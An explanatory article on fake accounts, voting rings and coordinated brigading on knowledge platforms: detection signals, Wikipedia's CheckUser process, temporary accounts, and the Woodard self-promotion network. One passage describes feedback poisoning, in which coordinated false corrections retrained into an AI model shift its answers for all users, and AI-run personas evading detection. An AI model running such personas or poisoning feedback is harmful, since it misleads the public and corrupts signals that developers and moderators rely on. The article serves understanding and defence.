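# Sockpuppets, voting rings and coordinated brigading on knowledge platforms

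## What fake accounts, voting rings and brigades are, and why they resemble honest agreement

On knowledge platforms such as Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Community Notes, members of the public, rather than paid editors, decide what counts as correct. Volunteers write Wikipedia and settle their disputes by discussion. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site where programmers vote answers up or down, and upvotes earn an answer's author reputation points. On the social network X, contributors to Community Notes write short corrections to other people's posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note once raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Each platform treats agreement among users as evidence that something is correct, so anyone who badly wants a particular answer to win has a reason to fake that agreement.

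### Three ways to manufacture agreement

The simplest way to fake agreement is for one person to open several accounts. A sockpuppet is an account whose owner also runs at least one other account and uses them to deceive. The owner is called the puppetmaster. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), a study of comment sections on news and entertainment sites, gives an example. The puppetmaster used one account to call a blog possibly the best he had ever read, and a second to reply with thanks and complain about Marvel fans who had no arguments of their own. A bystander rudely told him to stop talking to himself.

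Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy allows editors to have a second account for purposes such as logging in from public computers or writing about something that would cause them trouble at home. It forbids using one to suggest "more support for a position than actually exists". Researchers often use "sockpuppet" more loosely. Kumar and colleagues counted every account whose owner had another. In 403 of the 1,350 groups they sorted by display name, the names were so alike that the owner was probably not hiding anything.

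A voting ring is a group of accounts that repeatedly vote for one another. Each account may well belong to a different person. *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2021) describes Stack Overflow users who team up to promote each other's posts and so collect high scores quickly. When users of the site discussed a spike in such rings in 2016, one of them was surprised that it had gone nearly six years without having to deal with any. Another wondered whether the rings had been there all along and nobody had managed to catch one. (Serial voting is a related abuse that needs no partner: one account casts many votes on one person's posts because of who wrote them.)

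In the third arrangement, somebody recruits real people, without fake accounts or traded votes. On Wikipedia, recruiting people to a discussion because of the side they are expected to take is called canvassing, and a separate, real person who joins to support one side is called a meatpuppet. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known case from outside the knowledge platforms. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and later cancelled. They inflated the expected attendance, kept other people from booking, and left the organisers with rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign under its rules on inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set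 out to mislead Facebook users.

Brigading, the broader term, means many accounts, real or fake, acting together on one target to change an outcome, so a single brigade can contain sockpuppets, ring members and recruits.

### Why counting accounts does not count people

Agreement is informative only to the extent that the people who agree made up their minds separately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgments to beat expert ones, depends critically on independence.

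Suppose that a typical rater judges a disputed statement correctly 70% of the time, and that before any votes the statement is as likely to be true as false. One vote in favour moves the odds that it is true to 7 to 3. Five independent votes in favour raise them to (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1. If one person casts all five votes, the page shows the same count, but the odds are still 7 to 3, even assuming that the person is trying to be right.

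Computer scientists call the many-accounts version of this difficulty the Sybil problem, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work among themselves. Many of these networks guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same task to several machines. The paper distinguishes an *entity*, the actual participant, from an *identity*, the name it appears under, which is all that other members of the network see. An entity with many identities may therefore receive the same task several times, and the safeguard then compares that entity's results with each other.

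Could the network simply test its members? Douceur worked through the options and proved a limit on each.

- The network can demand effort, for example by setting each identity a computational puzzle. An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can then pass as fifty members.
- The puzzles must go out to everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves one, frees the machine, and solves the next under a new name, without limit.
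- The network can let existing members vouch for new ones. If ten vouchers are enough, ten colluding members can admit any number of invented ones.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under assumptions that no large network can meet.

A website has a central authority, its operator, who could verify identities. But a site that opens an account for anyone with an email address doesn't use that authority, and the result is much the same as having none. One person can easily create many accounts, so the number of accounts that agree doesn't show how many people do. Stricter identity checks would help against sockpuppets, but they would also burden people with good reasons for anonymity. They would do nothing about a voting ring of five real programmers or a crowd of real recruits, since all of them would pass.

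Wikipedia's rules partly avoid the need to tell sockpuppets from honest agreement. Editors are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes. In 2005 the site's Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that rules on disputes, also decided that when nobody can tell one user with sockpuppets from several users with similar editing habits, the community may treat them as one user. This is a sensible way to protect a decision, but it is hard on honest people who happen to agree.

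The same difficulty arises for AI models in public use, because they can learn from their users' corrections. The product may store a correction as a memory, a note that the software supplies to the model in later conversations. A memory affects only the users who share it, often just one. Or the developer may collect ratings and conversations and train a later version on them, commonly by preference tuning, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. This training affects everyone who uses that version. Feedback is hard to interpret even when users are sincere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes replies that supply a correction from those that only point out an error, ask for clarification or rephrase the request, and its subtitle calls user feedback "noisy as a learning signal". A false correction, which tells the model that a right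 answer is wrong or a wrong one right, can look exactly like a true one. A developer who cannot check every claim will be tempted to trust corrections that many users make, and faked agreement exploits that trust. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers periodically retrain models on ordinary users' feedback, and finds that a small amount of false feedback can change a model's answers for everybody. Deliberately supplying false feedback for this purpose is called feedback poisoning.

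### Six families of detection signal

A detection signal is a measurable trace that is more common among coordinated accounts than among independent ones, though independent accounts can leave it too. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers on coordinated behaviour and concluded that the field still lacks a statistically grounded definition of it, including an agreed baseline for how much similarity to expect among people who are not coordinating. Investigators therefore mostly have to judge for themselves how much similarity is suspicious. The signals they use fall into six families.

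*Shared technical data* includes internet (IP) addresses and browser details. On Wikipedia, a few trusted volunteers can look these up with a restricted tool called CheckUser. Two accounts at one address may have the same owner, but they may also belong to housemates, or to strangers among the thousands who share a country-wide proxy. Kumar and colleagues discarded the busiest 5% of addresses in each community for this reason. Accounts with no technical link may still have the same owner, since a puppetmaster may have used another connection.

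*Shared timing and targets* means that accounts act on the same items, often at about the same time. When the action is a rating, the term is co-rating. The studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed use time windows from one second to more than a week. Short windows tend to pick out tightly organised campaigns, while spontaneous human behaviour needs longer ones. Many of the methods also give more weight to agreement on obscure items than on popular ones, since many unconnected people react to a viral post. Honest accounts can show the same pattern, mainly because they are reacting to the same news. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) therefore treats unusual similarity as a sign of coordination particularly where outside events are unlikely to have produced it. It is often hard to establish that they didn't, and Schroeder and colleagues concede that activity in genuine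 grassroots campaigns also comes in bursts.

*Concentration on one beneficiary* means that one person gains from many of the votes. In Kumar and colleagues' data, two accounts with the same owner voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for random pairs of ordinary users. Stack Overflow has looked for anomalous voting since December 2008, when a daily script began to cancel the worst of it, according to the site's *More Voting Anomalies* (2009). But a programmer who keeps finding one expert's answers useful will also produce a lopsided voting record, even if the two have no arrangement.

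*Similar writing or content* was once a natural sign to look for. Kumar and colleagues found in 2017 that two sockpuppets of one owner wrote more like each other than either did like an ordinary user, but at the time a puppetmaster generally had to write every post by hand. A language model can now give each account a different voice, and *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people detect machine-written text only 50 to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI-run personas can also vary their posting rhythms, which weakens the timing signals that caught older bots. Honest users, meanwhile, can match word for word because they copied the same sentence from the same manual.

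*Account history* includes an account's age, its earlier activity and its range of interests. Operators tend to create fake accounts in batches, so one method that Mannocci and colleagues describe compares the number of accounts created each day with the recent daily average and flags spikes. Wikipedia editors may give new users much less weight in vote-like discussions, especially when many newcomers express the same opinion. But a real newcomer who arrives during a controversy has as little history as a fake one.

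The last family, *effects on outcomes*, covers changes in the discussion as a whole rather than the behavior of individual accounts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports simulations in which adding 80 opposing AI agents to a discussion raised the proportion of "against" positions by 12.5% on abortion and by 33.2% on capitalism, although each message looked organic by itself. An investigator can use such a shift to decide where to look, but it is little help in deciding whom to blame, because good new evidence should also shift a discussion.

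### Why a good detector still flags mostly innocent accounts

These signals all have innocent causes, so any detector built on them will flag some innocent accounts, votes or corrections. How much these false positives matter depends heavily on how rare the abuse is.

If 1% of a platform's 10,000 accounts are abusive, it has 100 abusive accounts and 9,900 innocent ones. Even a detector that catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags only 2% of the innocent ones would flag 95 abusive accounts and 198 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, would be 95 out of 293, or about 32%. A moderator who blocked every flagged account would block about two innocent accounts for each abusive one.

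Catching more of the abusive accounts would barely improve precision. A detector that found all 100 would still have a precision of only 34%. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision to about 83%. Another approach is to flag only accounts that two detectors agree on. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together flag about 90 abusive accounts and 4 innocent ones, for a precision of 96%. But their mistakes may be related, because innocent similarities often occur together. Two flatmates who share a connection probably also share a time zone and some interests, and may well join the same discussion on the same evening.

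Moreover, most of the six families concern relations between accounts, and there are far more pairs than accounts. Ten thousand accounts form 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 50 million. Mannocci and colleagues report that some studies analyse as little as 1% of their data because comparing every pair takes so much computation. Having more pairs also means more coincidental matches. If the 100 abusive accounts belong to 50 puppetmasters with two accounts each, there are 50 guilty pairs to find. A test that wrongly matches only one innocent pair in a million would still flag about 50 innocent pairs, as many as the guilty ones.

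Kumar and colleagues labelled two accounts as sockpuppets only if, in at least three different discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. They deliberately favoured precision, because looser criteria might have found more of the real sockpuppets but would have produced more false positives.

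## How Wikipedia investigates sockpuppets with the CheckUser tool

On the English Wikipedia, an editor who suspects sockpuppetry files a complaint, and other editors weigh the evidence in public. A checkuser, one of a few dozen volunteers with access to the CheckUser tool, may add evidence from private connection data. Although the tool is the best-known part of the system, most cases are decided mainly on the accounts' public activity.

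### Which extra accounts the policy allows

Wikipedia applies its rules to each person, however many accounts they have. For example, an editor may undo other people's work on a page at most three times in 24 hours, counted across all their accounts. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy allows extra accounts for many purposes, such as running bots, seeing the site as a newcomer does, managing a class of students, or reserving a name that an impersonator might want. Someone with a bad past can abandon an account and make a "clean start" with a new one, as long as the old account is not under sanction and the new one stays out of the old disputes. Wikipedia also tolerates a few joke accounts. Editors should normally link their accounts publicly, unless they need a second one for privacy.

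Faking support is only one of the forbidden uses of multiple accounts. An editor also may not return under a new name during a block, split their editing history between accounts to hide a pattern, or pose as a neutral bystander in a discussion of their own other account. Some people keep a "good hand" account for useful work and a "bad hand" one for vandalism. Others use a "strawman" account to argue the opposing side so offensively or stupidly that they discredit it. Because a strawman account opposes its owner's main account, an automatic search for accounts that take the same side would miss it.

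The policy is strict about undisclosed accounts. If someone edits the same article from two such accounts, investigators may treat even copy-editing as sockpuppetry, and innocent intentions are not usually an excuse. Telling the Arbitration Committee about a private account beforehand does not give its owner immunity. This is harsh on a careless person with a good reason for privacy, but it means investigators don't have to work out anyone's motives.

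### The complaint and the decision to run a check

A case begins on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, where the filer names the oldest account as the suspected puppetmaster. The filer must supply evidence at once, in the form of "diffs", links that show exactly what a given edit changed. Investigators turn away vague complaints. In most cases the filer should not notify the accused, since an administrator or a clerk can do that later. (Administrators are volunteers with the power to block accounts, and clerks are experienced editors who keep the cases in order.)

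In *Sockpuppet investigations/Axjuo* (2024), the filer pointed out as evidence that two accounts had both started editing in May 2023, gone quiet from June, and come back in December. Matching gaps are harder to explain by a shared interest than matching opinions are, though two students with the same term dates might show the same gaps.

A clerk or an administrator then compares the accounts' behaviour, which Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets describes as the most important tool for reaching a decision. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet investigations, behaviour alone is usually enough, and administrators can block obvious, disruptive sockpuppets without a technical check. The guide says filers commonly request a check because the behaviour is suspicious but not clear enough for a block, or because they suspect the puppetmaster has other unnoticed accounts, known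 as sleepers.

A clerk endorses or declines each request for a check, and a checkuser who receives an endorsed request makes a fresh decision and can still refuse. Checkusers may also run a check that nobody requested, but the policy prohibits "fishing", which means using the tool on an account without good cause specific to that account. They also turn down people who ask to be checked to prove their innocence.

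The rule against fishing protects privacy and probably also makes the results more accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that CheckUser finds a technical link for 60% of pairs of accounts that share an owner and 2% of pairs that don't. A link is 30 times as likely if the accounts share an owner. If the public edits already suggest a 50% chance that two accounts share an owner, a link raises the probability to about 97%. If a checkuser picks two accounts on a hunch that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the same link raises the probability to only about 3%.

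With the same figures, a check that finds nothing would be weak evidence of innocence. It would lower a 50% chance of guilt only to about 29%, because 40% of the guilty pairs have no link to find. People who volunteer for a check are also more likely than most to know beforehand that it will find nothing.

### What CheckUser shows

Meta-Wiki's *Help:CheckUser*, the manual for the tool, describes three kinds of search. A checkuser can look up the IP addresses an account has used, the accounts that have edited from an address, or the edits made from an address. The searches by address also work on a range, which can cover 65,536 addresses in IPv4. The checkuser enters a reason for each search, and the software logs the search with that reason.

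The tool lists the *user agent* beside each address, a line of text that identifies the browser, its version and the operating system. Two accounts on one address are more suspicious if they use the same unusual browser than if their browsers differ. User agents became weaker evidence when Google's Chrome began to include less detail in them. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's software developers track their work, the developers responded by extending the tool to collect *client hints*, a newer format in which Chrome supplies the missing details separately. Firefox and Safari did not support client hints when the developers wrote up the task, so the extra detail covered only some users.

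The tool also lists *forwarded addresses*. A proxy is a machine that passes on other people's traffic, so a website sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. Some proxies attach a list of the addresses a request has passed through, starting with the user's own computer. This list can help a checkuser tell apart two people in the same office, but it is weaker evidence than the main address because a sender can forge it.

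The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, keeps this connection data for only 90 days. A checkuser can therefore compare a new account with one that was active last month, but generally not with one that stopped editing last year. Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images, labels such cases "stale" on its *Requests for checkuser* page. Public edits don't expire, which is one reason long-running cases depend so heavily on editing behaviour.

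### False matches and false clearances

An IP address identifies a connection, often only temporarily, because many internet providers reassign addresses. If one customer edits Wikipedia in the morning and disconnects, the provider may give the same address to a neighbour who edits in the evening. Some providers reassign addresses at every session and others hardly ever do, so Meta-Wiki's manual advises caution about declaring a match unless the two accounts used the address at nearly the same time. Mobile networks make accounts harder to match because they commonly put many customers behind one address and move each phone between several addresses. When two accounts share a proxy, the manual advises checkusers to find out how large the organisation behind it is before drawing any conclusions from the match.

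These arrangements can also hide a real link. For customers of the internet provider AOL, which sent each page request through a different proxy, the manual simply tells checkusers that they are out of luck. (Some of this advice is old. The manual's sample result features a version of Firefox from 2007.)

Open proxies are a harder problem because anybody can use them and their addresses don't lead back to a person. An account that appears in several countries in quick succession is probably using them. Wikipedia therefore blocks open proxies from editing altogether. According to *What's happening with proxy blocks?* (2022), the rule came out of a mailing-list discussion among about a dozen people some 18 years earlier and became a global policy in 2006. Opponents argued at the time that people behind China's "Great Firewall" need proxies to reach the internet safely. They were right that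 the rule would harm honest editors who have particular reason to hide their location.

Proxy blocking has since become a large automated operation. Ryan McGrady studied more than 20 million entries in the English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024. Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, reproduce his finding that pre-emptive, automated blocks of open proxies have accounted for most blocking since 2020. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* reports that administrators run bots to block proxies before anyone misuses them. The 20 million entries therefore can't be used as a count of sockpuppets, or even of people who broke a rule.

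### The grades of finding

After a check, the checkuser usually publishes a grade and withholds the data behind it. Meta-Wiki's manual permits checkusers to name a large internet provider or a country, but recommends giving no detail when in doubt. The guide to filing cases lists six grades and sets no fixed penalty for any of them. It requires cases to be decided on the evidence as a whole, and the last column of the table shows the consequences of this rule.

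| Grade | What the checkuser reports | What an administrator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The accounts belong to the same user | Block the sockpuppets indefinitely; repeated confirmations lead to a ban |
| Likely | The accounts probably have the same operator | Block if the public edits point the same way |
| Possible | The data fit one operator, without singling one out | Block only on substantial evidence from behaviour |
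| Inconclusive | The data don't settle the matter | Decide on behaviour |
| Unlikely | The data point towards different operators | Usually take no action, unless the behaviour is compelling |
| Unrelated | The tool found no connection | The same: the accounts may still have one owner |

The guide expressly allows an adverse decision even after a check finds accounts "unrelated" (the last row), if their behaviour makes a common owner clear or likely. This surprises people because "unrelated" sounds as if the accounts have been cleared.

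### Blocks, bans and appeals

If the investigators decide that an account is a sockpuppet, an administrator should block it indefinitely. The administrator also decides what to do about the main account. A block is a technical barrier on an account or address, while a ban is a decision that a person is no longer welcome under any name. If a checkuser confirms sockpuppetry at least twice after an initial indefinite block, the community considers the person banned without further discussion.

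Blocks can affect people who did nothing wrong. With the "autoblock" option, a block also stops other accounts from editing through the blocked user's IP address, for 24 hours from each attempt to edit. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy therefore advises people who share a connection to declare it on their user pages. Couples, flatmates and colleagues who edit with the same aims may count as one user, and they should avoid the same topics if they don't want to disclose the link.

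The Arbitration Committee hears appeals against blocks based on CheckUser data, and does so in private because the evidence is private. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee appeals page lists 49 appeals declined in the first quarter of 2021, including appeals against other kinds of block but not those the committee dismissed without discussion. This figure cannot show how often checkusers are wrong, because innocent people will find it hard to rebut technical evidence they cannot see, and guilty people have good reason to appeal anyway.

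### Caseload and backlog

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee statistics page lists 31,210 logged CheckUser checks between November 2023 and April 2024, with monthly totals from 4,408 to 6,041. About 60 people had access to the tool at some point in those six months, but one volunteer ran 5,193 of the checks, a sixth of the total. These totals don't show how many cases were investigated, since one case may need many checks or none.

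On 11 December 2025, the investigations page carried a backlog notice and listed 80 open cases, the oldest from 13 August. A checkuser had already finished the technical work in 35 of them, 13 of which dated from before November. These 35 cases were waiting for someone to read the edits and decide, so more connection data would have helped little. Many other cases on the page had closed within a day, so the delay falls mainly on the difficult ones.

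### Temporary accounts replace public IP addresses

Until November 2025, anyone could see the IP address of a person who edited the English Wikipedia without logging in. Ordinary editors could compare addresses and spot when one person had made several edits, without help from a checkuser. *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025), published on 20 October in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, *The Signpost*, reported that the Wikimedia Foundation would stop showing these addresses publicly on 4 November. The change went ahead after more than a thousand other wikis had adopted it, according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025).

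A logged-out editor now receives a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-01234-78. According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, the site ties the name to a cookie, a small file in the person's browser that lasts at most 90 days. The name stays the same when the person's IP address changes, so other editors can follow someone on a mobile network more easily than before. But a different device or browser gets a different name. To limit abuse, the site allows at most six new temporary accounts from one IP address in 24 hours.

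Checkusers can still see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts for 90 days after each edit, as can administrators who accept the access policy and editors who have been granted a special viewing right on request. They may say publicly that two temporary accounts share an address if they reasonably believe it necessary, but they generally may not reveal the address. Checkusers usually won't link a named account to a temporary one, because anyone with the viewing right could then look up the temporary account's address and learn the named user's address.

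The Foundation soon adjusted these rules, as Sifaoui (2025) describes in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. The December version replaced wording that limited access to an "as-needed" basis with a list of permitted purposes, such as investigating vandalism and harassment. It also explicitly barred administrators from connecting a temporary account to its IP address in the public reason for a block. Editors no longer lose the right to view addresses over a single mistaken disclosure, but they can lose it for a repeated pattern of disclosures, for intentional misuse or by decision of the local community.

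The new system has moved some investigative work from the public to a smaller group. According to a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, Foundation staff planned to study how the system affects the fight against abuse. The change caused some early confusion, and by December the investigations page included a request that editors not report accounts merely because their names all had the new format.

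### Suggested investigations

The complaints procedure depends on somebody noticing suspicious activity. In 2025, for example, one editor's investigation exposed the accounts that had promoted the composer David Woodard. In August of that year, Foundation developers were building a feature that shows suspicious accounts to checkusers without a complaint. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, the aim was to combine signals that the site already collects and show checkusers the accounts they point to for follow-up. The developers marked the project as complete in late October.

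The developers have kept much of the feature secret. Many of the related tasks are closed to the public, and one developer declined to discuss some of the feature's limitations openly. Secrecy makes the signals harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the feature with the classifiers that researchers have trained on sockpuppets' writing and activity, or working out how many innocent accounts it flags.

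The feature is also in slight tension with the ban on fishing. A software alert about a particular account may well justify a check, and a checkuser still decides whether to run it, but under the older procedure the cause was usually a set of public edits that anyone could read and dispute. In *Suggested investigations*, Izno (2025) asked the developers in September 2025 to fill in the logged reason automatically when a checkuser starts from an alert, and they did so. This saves typing, though it may make the log less useful to an auditor, who learns which alert prompted the check but not necessarily what the checkuser thought of it.

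### The privacy objection

CheckUser lets volunteers examine private data about people who often don't know they are under suspicion. Defenders of the tool usually say its safeguards are tight, a claim that an incident in 2025 tested. Checkusers sign a confidentiality agreement, need a reason for every check, and leave a log entry that others can inspect.

In May 2025 the Arbitration Committee noticed that a Wikimedia Foundation employee had run a large number of checks on the English Wikipedia. *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article* (JPxG, Bri and Soni, 2025) reprints the statements that followed in July. Jan Eissfeldt, who leads the Foundation's trust and safety work, wrote that the checks were for a safety risk assessment, but admitted that they went beyond the minimum necessary and were inadequately logged. Eissfeldt attributed this to human error. The Foundation told the committee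 that it had not shared the data and had destroyed it. It promised to provide training and to inform the committee of any future use involving more than ten actions.

Some editors called this a serious breach of trust. Others replied that the employee had at least used a tool that leaves a record, when many people with database access could have read the same information directly. Both points seem fair. The committee caught the problem, but the Foundation's legal department governs staff use of the tool, and the rules that bind volunteer checkusers don't apply to staff. The public never learned whom the employee had checked or why.

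One commenter, Bawolff, argued that the controls are in the wrong place because most of the Foundation's technical staff and some volunteers can search another internal system that holds everything CheckUser shows and more, with far fewer controls. If that is correct, tighter rules for checkusers would protect editors less than tighter rules for the underlying logs. Courts can also compel the Foundation to hand over stored data. In the same summer, a Portuguese court ordered it to disclose the IP and email addresses of eight editors who had written about a businessman. Deleting connection data sooner would reduce that danger, but checkusers would then have less than 90 days to compare a new account with an old one.

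## The David Woodard network, found by a Wikipedia editor in 2025

A campaign to promote the American composer and artist David Woodard ran on Wikipedia for about ten years, while the site keeps CheckUser data for only about three months. By mid-2025, 335 of Wikipedia's language editions had an article about him. In *The article in the most languages*, published in Wikipedia's newspaper on 9 August 2025, Grnrchst called the campaign possibly the largest self-promotion operation in the site's history. The operation involved as many as 200 accounts and even more proxy IP addresses.

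Woodard, born in 1964, built replicas of the Dreamachine, a flickering light device, and composed "prequiems", music to be played before somebody's death. He had attracted some press coverage, and established editors wrote about him on the German Wikipedia in 2010 and the English one in 2014. Grnrchst found only four more articles that established editors had started on their own. Two machine translations from 2020 also seem to have been unrelated to the campaign. The other articles gave a false impression that hundreds of separate communities had taken an interest in him. People treat the number of languages in which someone has an article as a measure of fame. In May 2025 a commenter on frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, used it to rank the most famous people in history. Woodard came first with 333 languages, ahead of Michael Jackson with 275 and Jesus with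 274.

### Photographs and name-drops, from 2014

The English article on Woodard appeared on 6 March 2014. Five days later, somebody opened an account called BarunH and soon used it to upload a close-up photograph of him. Within two hours of the upload, a logged-out editor at a French IP address added the photograph to the article. In May 2015, BarunH uploaded a photograph of the musician Judy Nylon, and an editor at an Atlanta IP address added it to her article minutes later. Wikipedia has since blocked both addresses as open proxies.

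The timing was suspicious because a stranger in another country is unlikely to find and use a new photograph within minutes. But two coincidences more than a year apart are easy to miss, and little else looked unusual. The addresses had no visible connection to BarunH, and adding a picture to an article is normally helpful.

The account Swmmng, opened in June 2015, had an even better cover because its history looked like that of a useful specialist. Its owner wrote a series of articles on Czech artists, several of them Woodard's in-laws, and Grnrchst considers this good work. Another account, Judgtastic, added trivia about Woodard to the English and French biographies of the singer Kurt Cobain, and other accounts and proxies soon copied the trivia into more languages.

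Such insertions continued throughout the campaign. On the English Wikipedia alone, Woodard's name was added to at least 93 articles, including those on pliers, the brown pelican and a German motorway. Many of the insertions cited works he had published himself. A list of all 93 articles makes it obvious who benefited, but an editor watching only the pliers article would have seen one odd sentence with a reference.

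The campaign also affected what readers could learn about Woodard. A San Francisco newspaper had reported on his trip to Nueva Germania, a settlement in Paraguay founded by German white supremacists. Someone complained on the English article's discussion page that the words "Pure Aryan" had disappeared from the headline in the citation, and Swmmng tried to remove the complaint. Every translation repeated the shortened headline, so comparing the citation across languages would not have revealed the missing words.

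### Mass translation, 2017 to 2019

Between August 2017 and March 2019, Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, about one every six days. Most were very short. The languages came from all over the world and included invented ones, so the author was almost certainly using machine translation. The volume made this phase easy to notice. It looked more like an eccentric hobby than sockpuppetry because Swmmng worked openly under one name, and Wikipedia doesn't forbid editors from focusing on one subject.

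From December 2018, logged-out editors also created articles about Woodard, 24 in all. One at a South Korean IP address wrote in Pennsylvania Dutch, and others at Finnish addresses wrote in Nahuatl, a Mexican language, and Kirundi, an African one. So many mismatches between place and language in articles about the same composer suggest that the editors used proxies, though an emigrant could explain any one of them.

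The best evidence that the logged-out editors were connected to Swmmng came on 11 March 2019, when a user called PiRSquared17 wrote to Swmmng to ask about the articles. The logged-out editors had been creating several a day, but they stopped that day and created only three more in the rest of the year. Strangers would have had no reason to stop because of a question on somebody else's page. Grnrchst suspects that the message alarmed the operator, though Swmmng's own last article had come five days earlier, so a coincidence is possible. The message stayed up until January 2025, when Swmmng deleted it.

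### A new account for each article, 2021 to 2025

Logged-out editors created more articles about Woodard in 2021, many of them from IP addresses around Vänersborg in Sweden. From December of that year until June 2025, 183 accounts created the articles instead, each writing one on a different Wikipedia, at about one a week. Grnrchst found that the accounts all followed the same routine, varying mainly in the exact number of minor edits. Each had a fairly generic name and a user page with a single image. Its owner made dozens of minor edits to unrelated articles, created the Woodard article, made a dozen or so more minor edits and stopped editing.

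This removed most of the signals that had made Swmmng conspicuous. No account was prolific, each had a harmless editing record, and they didn't need to edit the same page. But the routine they shared was itself a signal. Suppose, for illustration, that one new author in ten follows this routine. One such author wouldn't be suspicious, but if ten unconnected newcomers wrote about the same man, the chance that all ten would follow it is one in ten billion. That calculation assumes the authors didn't influence one another. A teacher who set a class the same exercise would break the assumption, but a class is unlikely to last three and a half years and have each student write in a different language.

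A few details also tied the disposable accounts to the older ones. In 2023 their articles began to include Woodard's middle name, James. The English article didn't have it until that December, when the account BardRapt added it, so anyone who used the name earlier can't have copied it from there. Logged-out editors, many in Prague, and more single-purpose accounts then added the name to dozens of existing articles. In March 2024 Swmmng, who had done little on the subject for about two years, added it to the Portuguese article. Swmmng had also once placed a photograph in the Turkish article with an edit summary identical to one that logged-out editors had used elsewhere.

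### Why no single edition saw the pattern

Each language edition of Wikipedia governs itself, as The Signpost (2025) explained in a guide for the US Congress. One new account and one new article appeared on the Tumbuka edition, which is written in a language of southern Africa. A local check would have found no second account to match with the first. One of the edition's users recalled feeling "hope and joy" that a small community had gained another native editor.

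Two larger editions did react. Polish editors noticed that an article by Swmmng was gibberish and moved it out of the main encyclopedia, but another account recreated it within a week. Italian editors found that their article had been created irregularly, deleted it, and kept it deleted when an account tried to bring it back. But the Italian editors may have had outside help. In an August Hacker News discussion, a commenter traced their deletion request to a reader of the May thread, where people had been looking at a list of the subjects with articles in the most languages.

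Grnrchst also started with the subject instead of a suspicious account, and checked who had created each of the 335 articles. Anybody could have listed the articles, because Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across languages. Grouping accounts by who benefits from their edits meant reading 335 page histories instead of comparing every newcomer on hundreds of sites with every other newcomer. This method also works on accounts that never edit the same page or even the same site.

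It is hard to know which subjects to investigate. Woodard stood out because the campaign had pushed him to the top of a list, above countries and Wikipedia itself. Somebody with articles in forty languages would probably not have attracted attention. Commenters on Hacker News wondered how many smaller schemes had gone unnoticed, which can't be determined from this case.

A subject can also have articles in many languages for innocent reasons. The May thread on frontpage mentions Šiprage, a Bosnian settlement of 992 people that had articles in 225 languages, one more than the internet had as a subject. One commenter guessed that an active local had made them with translation software. If so, grouping by beneficiary would flag Šiprage too, and an investigator would need to find something like the Woodard accounts' repeated routine before suspecting deception.

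### What the 90-day limit left

When Grnrchst published the full findings on Wikipedia's coordination site, Meta-Wiki, on 30 June 2025, CheckUser's connection data went back only to about the start of April. At one new account a week, that would have covered about 13 of the 183 disposable accounts. The data on Swmmng's mass translations had expired six years earlier. A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the links between the main accounts, but it can hardly have relied on fresh connection data for those that had long been inactive, such as one last used in 2017.

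An earlier case would have made the limit much less damaging. If checkusers had started looking in 2022, they could have compared each new account with those from the previous few weeks and linked them in a chain, at least where the operator reused a proxy. Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet investigations notes that finding previously undiscovered accounts in past cases is often enough to justify a new check, but this helps only after someone has opened a first case.

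Grnrchst reconstructed ten years of activity from the public edit histories, which still showed logged-out editors' IP addresses. Those addresses revealed the clusters in Prague, Hong Kong and Sweden. Temporary accounts now hide them. Anyone investigating a similar campaign will still have the times, targets and wording of the edits, but will know much less about where the logged-out editors were.

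### The clean-up

Grnrchst had posted a preliminary report on Meta-Wiki before the full one. Stewards, volunteers with powers across all Wikipedia editions, responded by deleting at least 235 articles from smaller editions that lacked the people to handle the problem themselves. They also blocked every single-purpose account they found on all editions.

Grnrchst and other volunteers then contacted the communities that still had an article and left the decision to them. Some communities agreed unanimously to delete it. In others, an administrator deleted it without discussion, or editors improved and kept it. In a couple of cases, editors criticised the report. After a month, 20 of the 335 articles were left, so the local communities had removed about 80.

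The mentions of Woodard in other articles are harder to clean up, because an editor has to find each one and decide whether a reliable, independent source supports it. Grnrchst recommended removing every mention without such a source, but had not been able to follow every lead and suspected that more accounts had not been found.

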